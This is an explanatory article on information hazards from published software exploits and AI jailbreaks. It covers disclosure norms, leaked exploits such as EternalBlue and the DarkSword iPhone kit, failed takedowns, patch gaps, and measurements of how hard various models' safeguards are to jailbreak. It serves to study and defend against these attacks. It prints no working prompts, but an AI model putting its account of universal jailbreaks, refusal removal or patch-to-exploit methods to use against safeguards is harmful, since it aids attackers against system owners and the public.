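# Information hazards from published exploits: why a released jailbreak or vulnerability cannot be recalled, and how disclosure norms respond

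## What is an information hazard, and when does an exploit become one?

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information, such as the genome of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. In computer security, the hazard can be an exploit, which is a working method or piece of code that lets someone break a system. Researchers often write exploits because the surest way to convince a company that its product has a flaw is to demonstrate it, but a thief can use the same code just as well. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to release such findings and to whom. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where people find ways to get models to break their safety rules, and where some models can find software flaws themselves.

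### The definition

The standard definition of an information hazard, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Only true information can be an information hazard. Bostrom leaves aside harm from falsehoods, such as a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. An exploit counts as true if it works, so a fake one that leaves its target untouched is not an information hazard.

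The harm must also come from the spread of the information. A dictator's order to invade conveys information and causes harm, but Bostrom does not count it because the harm comes from the command. He does count information that could spread but hasn't yet, so an exploit stored only on its finder's laptop already qualifies, since someone could steal the laptop.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that a hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. It also notes that the harm can fall on someone other than the person who learns the information, unlike when someone gives away the ending of a film. Exploits usually harm the owner of the system, who may never have heard of the flaw.

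On this definition, nearly every working exploit is an information hazard from the day someone writes it, so the label does little to distinguish one release from another. The important difference is how much each release adds to what an attacker could already do, which is usually called uplift. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well AI models withstand attack, propose asking whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. An exploit for a program that nobody runs any more gives almost no uplift, even though the information is true and easy to copy.

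### The vocabulary of flaws and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988, defines the term more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. This includes bad configurations as well as programming mistakes. An exploit uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written only to show that the vulnerability is real.

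A patch is an update that corrects the flaw, issued by the vendor, the company or group that maintains the product. A vulnerability with no patch yet is a zero-day, and Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* also uses the term for an exploit of such a vulnerability. After the vendor releases a patch, each running copy of the product stays vulnerable until its user installs it. The time between release and installation is the patch gap.

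A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from giving harmful help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses several at once: it trains the model to refuse, restricts who has access, monitors use afterwards, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unblocks a wide range of harmful ones. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, so the developer cannot patch every copy.

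### Four forms of the hazard

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. Four of these forms matter for exploits, and a single release can involve all four.

A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. In security, exploit code is the obvious example, but a patch can also be a data hazard. After several security patches were released for React, a widely used framework for building websites, a researcher named Anand downloaded the record of the code changes. With a language model's help, he turned it into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Experienced specialists used to need days to do this.

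An **idea hazard** is a general idea that creates a risk even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all that a suitably prepared developer needs. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes a similar case in machine learning, an advisory that attackers can induce errors in any system that learned to classify inputs by gradient descent, a very common training method. The idea applies to a whole family of products rather than a specific one, and it left CERT/CC unsure whom to ask for a fix.

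An **attention hazard** arises when someone points to information that is already public. Stewart and Cross (2013) studied announcements that attackers were already using a particular vulnerability. Defenders want this news so they can decide what to fix first. But other attackers also learn from it that the vulnerability works in practice, which can lead more of them to use it.

The **template hazard** fits exploits less neatly. Bostrom was thinking of things that people imitate, such as a rival firm's organisation or a bad role model. The nearest equivalent among exploits is a jailbreak template, reusable wording into which anyone can insert a forbidden request. Maple and colleagues tried eleven attacks on eight open-weight models and found that role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most effective. They published that result but withheld the templates.

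### A ladder of released detail

A finder who goes public can choose how much to release, and each additional level of detail leaves an attacker with less work to do.

Suppose a company sells a booking program called Larkspur to a few thousand hotels, and a researcher discovers how a stranger could read the guests' records. The program is invented, as are the skill levels and times below.

| What the researcher releases | In the Larkspur case | What remains for the attacker |
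|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | "Larkspur has a serious flaw" | An expert searches the whole program for weeks |
| Where it lies | "The flaw is in the invoice feature" | An expert searches one component for a day or two |
| How it works | An explanation of the programming mistake | A competent programmer writes the exploit in an afternoon |
| Working code | A program that copies one hotel's records | Anyone who can run a program needs a few minutes per hotel |
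| An automated tool | A tool that locates every hotel with Larkspur and copies all the records | Anyone at all starts the tool and waits |

The lower three rungs mostly save time for people who already have some skill. Working code lets people who could never have written it carry out the attack, and there are far more of them. The tool then removes the limit on how many victims one person can reach.

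Like a software vulnerability, a jailbreak can be disclosed in increasing detail, from the news that a model has one, to an explanation of the trick, to a working prompt, to a program that generates new prompts on demand. Using a finished prompt can take even less skill than running exploit code, since the attacker may only need to paste it. But some jailbreaks need skilled prompting and many retries, so Anthropic rates how hard a technique is to obtain separately from how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. The attacker may also need expertise in the subject to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

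Even the lowest rung, announcing only that a flaw exists, can do damage because it helps attackers decide where to search. Bostrom points out that an adversary has countless avenues to choose from and has to find the promising ones. An attacker with no hint could spend a month examining Larkspur and find nothing, so they may never start. Once the researcher has announced a serious flaw, the attacker knows there is something to find. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises finders, "Don't tease". In the centre's experience, a skilful person who knows only that some feature of a product has a vulnerability can discover it alone. Strictly, that hint is on the second rung because it identifies the feature.

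AI agents appear to make it easier to turn a hint about a vulnerability into an exploit. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, shared a security fix for public discussion. Within about ten minutes, strangers were probing his website (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy then tried the attack with his own agents. One model refused, but another wrote the exploit from a vague description in under a minute, according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of a vulnerability is now enough to produce an exploit.

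The probes are weak evidence for that conclusion, because whoever sent them could have read the fix itself, which reveals much more than a rumour. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more relevant, but it concerned one flaw, and the man who described it to the agents already knew what it was. The experiment shows that a rough hint can be enough, but not how often it would be enough to know only that a flaw exists.

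### Finder, vendor, user and attacker

How much detail people want released depends on their role. The finder of a vulnerability may want credit, payment or a conference talk, and CERT/CC often sees reports increase a few months before the big security conferences. Many finders also believe that publicity makes vendors act. The vendor wants time to write the patch. Some vendors would prefer that the flaw never became public, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press.

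The user, whom CERT/CC usually calls the "deployer", runs the product and has to install the patch. The term covers a hospital's IT department as well as a person with a phone. Users need to know that the problem exists, how urgent it is and what to do. The attacker wants any information that saves work, and is not bound by any agreement with the other three to keep quiet until the patch is ready.

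According to CERT/CC, vendors say it is irresponsible to disclose a flaw before there is a patch, and finders respond that it is irresponsible for vendors to take so long to produce one. CERT/CC adds that users ask who is responsible for fixing the flaw "while knowing the answer all too well".

Disclosure causes conflict partly because vendors and users need different levels of detail. A vendor often wants a proof of concept to reproduce the fault. Most users don't need one, which is the reasoning behind what CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls limited disclosure. The finder withholds the exploit code or other technical details but tells users enough to protect themselves. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including a proof of concept. Users can then judge the danger for themselves and other researchers can confirm the finding, but attackers get the same information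 on the same day.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers is both vendor and deployer, and its customers have nothing to install. The attacker is often one of those customers, and the person harmed by a successful jailbreak may never have used the model.

### Why a hazard is not yet a reason for secrecy

Bostrom catalogues the harms information can do, and he says plainly that he is not weighing them against its benefits. Near the end of the paper, he cautions that in many cases "the best response is no response". He adds that the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after counting every hazard. Ignorance has its own dangers, often greater ones, as when a hotel leaves the invoice feature on because it has never heard of the flaw in Larkspur.

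Even when a hazard calls for action, suppression is only one option. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, as it often does with vulnerabilities, and the remedy may be to provide more. CERT/CC observes that a public warning without a remedy can favour the adversary until one arrives. At that point, users still need a patch or a temporary workaround.

Bostrom also gives reasons to distrust people who ask for secrecy. Restrictions on information have often served special interests, and a vendor has an interest in hiding an embarrassing flaw. Clumsy suppression can also backfire by revealing to an adversary that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

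He sketches a case for steering research away from dangerous knowledge and a case for nearly unlimited free inquiry, and declines to choose between them. For software, we need evidence to determine whether publication does more harm than good, because the definition does not settle it. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites Carnegie Mellon research which found that neither telling everyone everything at once nor never telling anyone anything is best for society. A finder still has to decide how much to release, to whom, and when.

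## Why can a released exploit not be recalled?

A finder who keeps an exploit private can still publish it later, but can't undo publication, because people the finder has never met will have copies. Several separate obstacles prevent recall, and a website or a court may remove one of them but leave the rest.

### Copies, forks and rebuilt code

The most obvious obstacle to recalling an exploit is that copying it takes almost no effort. Recovering a stolen rifle takes it away from the thief, but an exploit is a file, often a small one, and someone can download it without removing the original or telling anybody. The finder can't list everyone who has a copy, let alone get them all to delete it. A jailbreak is even easier to copy, because it is often just a passage of text that fits in a screenshot.

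Some copies of a released exploit are public and stay online after the original is deleted. Any user of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, can "fork" a public project, which means copying it to their own account. If the owner deletes the project, GitHub leaves the forks up and makes one of them the new parent. Archives such as Software Heritage, a non-profit library of source code, also collect public projects, and deleting a project from GitHub does not remove their copies.

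Deleting every copy of an exploit would not stop programmers who had read and understood the code from rewriting it. The vendor's patch also helps people who never saw the original build their own version. In March 2021, the security firm Praetorian demonstrated this on Exchange, Microsoft's email server (Malwarebytes, 2021). Its researchers compared the program before and after the patch and worked backwards from the changes to the flaw. This took expertise, but Anand's 30-minute React exploit suggests that language models now make rebuilding much faster.

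AI training may also preserve a published exploit. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a model trained next year could learn an exploit published this year, and deleting the web page would not remove it from the model. Language models are at least known to memorize some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output hundreds of passages word for word from its training data, including some that appeared in only one document.

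That falls well short of showing that a published exploit taught a later model to attack something. Developers filter their training data, and a capable model might work out the same attack without having seen it. Separating these explanations would require comparing models trained with and without the published text. Until then, the idea that training makes an exploit permanent is a conjecture.

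### EternalBlue, from stockpile to worm

The US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly wrote EternalBlue, the best-known exploit that nobody could recall. It used a vulnerability the agency had found in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another machine without a password and without anyone there clicking on anything. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post* in 2017.

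In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. The agency reportedly then warned Microsoft about the flaw that its EternalBlue tool exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online for anyone to download. About a month later, researchers at RiskSense had rewritten it for Metasploit, a free toolkit that security staff use to test their own defences.

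On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, which the US and British governments later attributed to North Korea. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it used EternalBlue to move between machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

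Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread the same day. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. The worm was programmed to shut down if the address answered.

Hutchins had disabled one program that used EternalBlue, but the exploit was still available. On 27 June, attackers used it again in NotPetya, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military. They planted the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and it soon spread far beyond the country. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) puts the cost at $870 million for the drug company Merck and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. It also reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion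 for NotPetya in total, and estimates of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry.

The leak was only one cause of that damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. Still, the exploit did serious harm twice within eleven weeks of its release, the second time after security departments worldwide had heard of it. Whether the NSA should have kept the flaw secret is a question for the rules on government stockpiling.

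### Two iPhone kits that changed hands

Coruna and DarkSword, two exploit kits for breaking into iPhones, followed a similar path in 2025 and 2026. An exploit kit bundles several exploits with code that picks the right one for each device. The victim only has to open a web page on a phone with an outdated system.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Coruna* (2026), traced the older kit through three sets of users. In February 2025, the group found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of Coruna. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial equipment suppliers, to target selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on a very large set of fake finance sites to attack vulnerable iPhones anywhere and search them for cryptocurrency wallets. Google learned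 the kit's name when one of these criminals carelessly put a debug version online.

Google's report confirms that the Coruna exploit kit moved from a spyware customer to criminals, but it does not identify who built the kit or explain how it changed hands. Google suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

The evidence about who built the kit is weaker. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, relays a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the US contractor L3Harris said its Trenchant division had developed at least part of it. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) examined the code and concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the tools used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had discovered in 2023, but this link does not identify the builder.

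A court case may explain the leak. In February 2026, a US judge sentenced Peter Williams, a former manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. Williams had stolen eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, the Department of Justice announced in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. According to a US Treasury statement quoted by Hansen of MeriTalk, the broker resold them to at least one unauthorised user. Neither announcement mentions Coruna, so the connection is an inference, although Schneier finds it likely. The court could make Williams forfeit a house, watches and $1.3 million, but had no way to recover the components.

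DarkSword is newer and attacks later versions of Apple's iOS, 18.4 to 18.7. It had several users before it became public. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes its use by customers of a Turkish surveillance firm, by the same suspected Russian spies who had used Coruna, and by a group that targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Their copies already differed, as the suspected Russian spies' version stopped at iOS 18.6 while the others had one that covered 18.7. Anyone trying to find and delete the kit would have to recognise every variant.

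Google published its findings on 18 March 2026, and within about a week somebody had uploaded a version of DarkSword to GitHub. A researcher at the security firm Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that the copy probably came straight from one of the Russian group's attack sites. Attacking people through a web page means sending the exploit to the victim's phone, so a researcher or a rival who visits the page may be able to save it.

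What happened next is unusually well recorded:

- On 26 March, Proofpoint saw a surge of emails from TA446, another Russia-linked group, posing as the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The links sent only iPhone users to the exploit kit, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*. It is not known whether any of the attacks succeeded.
- In July, the company Censys found a Chinese-speaking operator with more than 100 web properties, most of them fake Amazon sign-in pages. The operator was running the leaked kit and not an imitation, The Hacker News (2026) reported, because one page was identical and the code still contained the original Russian comments.
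- Between May and November, criminals used more than 480 advertising domains to deliver exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, counted over 47 targeted countries.

Roshan and Stein, who work for the advertising-security company Confiant, also found a file in which the criminals matched each iOS version to a kit. For phones already patched against DarkSword, the file selected a kit called GhostWave, which reuses part of DarkSword's code. This shows criminals building on the leaked material after Apple had fixed the original flaws. Some of the files GhostWave needed were missing, so the find doesn't show how well it works.

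Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*, reports that by November 2026 about three quarters of the iPhone infections found by the security company iVerify came from criminal campaigns using Coruna and DarkSword. The figure comes from iVerify's own customers, and the company did not disclose how many phones it checked. About one consumer scan in 935 found an infection. The figure also combines the two kits, and Coruna reached criminals without any known public leak, so the GitHub upload can't explain the whole shift from use by spies to use by thieves.

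### Jailbreak prompts in circulation

Shen, Chen, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. Over that year, sharing shifted from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, so a moderator who deleted forum posts would increasingly have missed the main supply. The researchers also found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

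Five of the prompts got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The 240 days measure only how long the text had stayed available, and a prompt can remain online long after a developer has made it useless. They also don't show that the prompts were hard to remove, since the study did not test a campaign to take them down. The figures describe models that the leading developers have long since replaced.

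### Two attempts at recall

In February 2007, a hobbyist posted to an internet forum a key for decrypting films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The key was a number that anyone could write down as 32 characters. In April, the industry group that ran AACS, the discs' encryption system, began trying to recall the key by sending legal demands to websites that displayed it.

Digg, a popular site where users voted on links, complied and deleted posts containing the key. On 1 May its users reposted it faster than the staff could remove it, and by the end of the day Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, had given up. A Google search for the key returned about 9,400 results that afternoon and nearly 300,000 by the next morning. People printed the key on T-shirts, set it to music and encoded it in the colours of a flag.

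The owner of the secret created this attention hazard. Most of the people who reposted the key had probably never wanted to decrypt a disc, and they learned of the key only because somebody was trying to suppress it. But the case is weak evidence of how often takedowns backfire, because a takedown that works quietly doesn't become famous. The key was also unusually attractive to repost, because it was short and spreading it felt like a protest against film studios. Fewer people would volunteer to repost code that empties strangers' cryptocurrency wallets.

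In March 2021, GitHub tried to recall something more dangerous. Microsoft had announced on 2 March that hackers were using four zero-days in Exchange, and it released patches. On 10 March, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub removed it within hours because attackers were exploiting the vulnerability, a spokesperson told Vice. Jang said he was fine with the removal and had wanted to give people a last chance to patch "before everything go burning".

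The code stayed available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). The removal also drew press coverage to the code. Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner, because it had left up exploits for other companies' patched products. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry four years earlier, disagreed. In an interview republished in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, he said he had seen GitHub remove malicious code aimed at other companies too.

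In June, GitHub changed its rules, and The Hacker News (2021) called the change a direct result of the criticism. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted exploits posted for research and let users appeal removals. GitHub kept the right to intervene when attackers use the site itself to deliver an exploit.

Under its current policy, GitHub usually responds to such abuse by putting the material behind a login, and removes it only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub states that they aren't meant to permanently remove copies from the site. So although GitHub is one of the companies best placed to attempt a recall, it only tries to interrupt attacks that are already under way.

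### What a takedown can still buy

Taking down a published exploit can still help a lot. Skilled attackers with good contacts will get the code anyway, but many attackers have neither skill nor contacts and use whatever they find by searching. If a takedown delays them by a few days, users have more time to install the patch.

A takedown protects more hotels when they are patching quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working code for the Larkspur flaw appears online while 2,000 hotels still lack the patch, and a tenth of the remaining hotels install it each day. If a takedown delays unskilled attackers by five days, 2,000 × 0.9⁵, or about 1,180, hotels are still vulnerable when those attackers get the code. The delay has protected roughly 820 hotels from them, even if the code is everywhere on the sixth day. If only 1% of the remaining hotels install the patch each day, the same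 delay protects about 100.

Exchange is the real case that best fits this argument. When Jang posted his code, the patch was eight days old, and administrators were hurrying to install it on the tens of thousands of servers that still lacked it. The code also needed repairs before it would run, so the least skilled attackers could not have used it immediately. But several hacking groups already had their own exploits, and anyone who wanted Jang's could find it on GitLab. GitHub may have prevented some attacks by removing the code, but no measurement confirms this.

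A takedown would have done less against EternalBlue. If the official attributions are right, the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya worked for governments and would hardly have depended on a public download link. Many of their victims had left the patch uninstalled for two or three months, so a few more days to install it would have protected few of them. The AACS takedown achieved nothing. Viewers had no reason to install anything that would stop the key from working, and when the group issued a new key for later discs, hobbyists extracted it before those discs reached the shops.

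DarkSword is harder to judge. TA446 was using the leaked version within days, too soon for most takedowns to matter, but the criminals' advertising campaign dates back only to 12 May, about seven weeks after the leak. Up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18 in March, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, and Apple had begun sending notices to the lock screens of outdated phones. Keeping the kit from ordinary criminals during those weeks could have protected everyone who updated in the meantime. GitHub would have had to remove the code before anyone likely to pass it on had saved a copy.

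## If the exploit cannot be recalled, can the flaw be fixed?

Once an exploit is public, people can change only the product it targets. Fixing the flaw stops the exploit from working, however many people have a copy, so a fix can succeed even when a takedown fails. How well a fix works depends on who controls the running copies of the product. Ordinary software runs on its users' machines, and a hosted AI model runs on the developer's servers. An open-weight model runs wherever someone has put the downloaded parameters, which may be on the attacker's own servers.

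| Target | Who has to act once a fix exists | What stays vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Every user | Each machine without the patch |
| Hosted AI model | The developer | Nothing, as far as the fix reaches |
| Open-weight model | Everyone who downloaded it | Every old copy that its holder keeps |

### Installed software and the patch gap

Suppose one million machines run a program with a published exploit. The vendor has released a patch, and every 30 days the owners of half the unpatched machines install it. After 30 days 500,000 machines are still exposed, after 60 days 250,000, and after 90 days 125,000. The number exposed after t days is 1,000,000 × 0.5^(t/30).

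An old exploit can still work on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. If owners patched half the remaining machines every 30 days, a rate invented for illustration, about 256,000 of every million machines would still have been exposed when WannaCry struck and about 88,000 when NotPetya did. If they patched half every 15 days instead, only 15,625 would be exposed after 90 days, an eighth as many as at the slower rate.

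Patching probably slows down over time. Devices that update themselves are patched first, and the last ones include machines that a factory can't easily switch off and machines that everyone has forgotten. If so, the formula overstates how quickly the final few per cent are patched. A vendor can remind users repeatedly, as Apple did with its lock-screen notices, but often can't install the patch itself.

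Users also have more patches to install. The research group Epoch AI counted around 2,500 disclosures in July 2026 among the vulnerabilities it tracks, about five times the record before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. An IT department that tests each patch before installing it will fall behind if the number of patches grows faster than its staff, and attackers now need less time to turn a patch into an exploit.

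### Hosted models: one change for every user

A hosted model has no patch gap, because when the developer changes a classifier on its servers, every user's next request goes through the new version, and a jailbreaker can't stay on the old one. Anthropic could fix Claude Fable 5 centrally in 2026, after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to it.

This is a large advantage over installed software, but it applies only to the developer's own models. If the same trick works on four companies' models, each company has to fix it, and an attacker can try another model if one refuses.

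A fix may also leave much of the flaw open. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of leading models for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security. They took most of their ideas from public papers, code and forums, but usually rewrote them. They expected the exact public prompts to work less well, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, but expected the ideas behind them to still work in new wording. They did not measure how much worse the original prompts did. But many of their rewritten attacks worked on two companies' models, so blocking popular prompts had not been enough there.

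After a fix, the level of detail released therefore matters differently for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Once a hotel has patched Larkspur, neither the explanation of the flaw nor the finished code works against that hotel. A finished jailbreak prompt may fail the next day, but its explanation still helps people write new ones.

A developer can fix a flaw in one subject without fixing it in others. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Ten of an expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten were universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects they tested, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

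### Why no complete fix is known

The flaw in Larkspur breaks a rule that a programmer can state exactly: a stranger must not read a guest's records. The patch can check every request against this rule, whatever the wording. Nobody has written an equivalent check for a language model, because whether an answer is dangerous depends on its meaning and often on what the person will do with it. For example, a nurse may ask the same question about a drug as someone planning to poison a person.

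Even specialists sometimes disagree about which requests are harmful. When FAR.AI had pairs of experts rate its test requests, they disagreed on some of the chemistry and explosives requests, probably because the same materials and procedures have legitimate uses. A developer has to use examples to train the model and its classifiers to make this distinction, and then hope that they make it correctly for wording that wasn't in the examples.

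Testing can't cover every possible wording. Timm and colleagues had 67 building blocks for attacks, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways, and they tested 1,500 of the combinations. A developer who runs such a test learns which of the tested attacks fail, but can't conclude that all the others would fail too. People also keep inventing new building blocks.

Developers can make the classifiers stricter, but stricter classifiers refuse more harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives ten million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones a day. One setting catches 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 10,000. A stricter setting catches 97 but wrongly blocks 0.5%, or 50,000. The stricter setting therefore stops seven more dangerous requests a day and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be justified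 if the seven concern a pandemic virus, but probably not if they concern picking a lock.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, notes that misuse may be easier to block without hurting good uses when the capability involved has few harmless applications. Few people have a legitimate reason to make a pathogen more lethal, for example. Harmful and legitimate uses overlap much more in computer security, because defenders need exploits too.

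### How hard the safeguards are to break

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness in the first system and apply it to requests about biological misuse. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes this roughly 40-fold increase in effort to extra layers of safeguards, such as classifiers that monitor a conversation as it happens.

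The factor of 40 is a rough guide because it compares one attack on each of two unnamed systems. It also comes from biology, the area developers defend most heavily. Xander Davies of AISI warned in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that a model can look very robust in its developer's own report while his team needs only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of forbidden request past its safeguards. He put the time needed at roughly 30 minutes to five hours across different developers' latest models.

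AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. If one person spends the seven hours finding a jailbreak and then publishes it, others can use it without repeating the work.

More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seemed to depend on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

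For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI set out to estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend. The team tested seven models from four companies, including the newest from each, on 360 harmful requests across five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). It tried 1,000 random combinations of its jailbreak building blocks, plus 500 that an experienced attacker had put together by hand. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject, so it did not have to unlock everything.

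| Newest model tested | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost of breaking a model varies by a factor of at least 240. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. A universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks alone cost $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

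The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend using FAR.AI's method, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more but can work better on well-defended models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got one of the two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

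The counts for the weak models may also be too low. An AI system graded the answers, and a human check of 600 of them found that it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2% of the failures. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers, because grading errors of that size could not explain the gap between dozens of successes and none. The ranking applies to mid-July 2026, and any of the four companies could have changed its safeguards since then.

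### Are fixes quick or slow?

Developers and outside testers disagree about how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. Google has said that it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reject this. They write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

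FAR.AI's results partly support Gleave. Every weakness the team found belonged to a known class, and other companies already run defences against those classes in their products. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against attacks that two competitors withstood, so at least some of what Google had left unfixed was fixable in July 2026. Gleave came to this view recently, as *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, says in its introduction that he was until lately "fairly bearish" about defending models against malicious users.

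But FAR.AI also reports that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, which sounds similar to Google's long-term effort. The two sides seem to be describing different tasks. A company that already has good classifiers may be able to block a reported jailbreak soon after adding it to their training examples, while a company without them has to build them first and then keep wrongful refusals low enough that customers stay. Even then, AISI's seven-hour jailbreak suggests that a patient expert may get through.

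Figures on how long developers take to fix a reported flaw would help settle the matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish them for each model, because outsiders currently can't see how quickly companies respond. Until someone does, the evidence that fixes are usually quick comes largely from the experience of people who report jailbreaks, and the evidence for Google's claim comes from Google itself.

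### Open-weight models: no way to reach the copies

The developer of an open-weight model can't apply any of these fixes to copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, and an honest company that uses the model in a product may well switch to it, but someone who downloaded the model to get help with an attack will keep the old one. Installed software differs mainly in that the person who has to install the patch is usually the person it protects, so a hotel that learns about the Larkspur flaw wants the patch.

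An attacker using an open model may not need a jailbreak. AISI says basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can switch off any classifiers supplied with it. The Decoder reports that, for this reason, AISI calls the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

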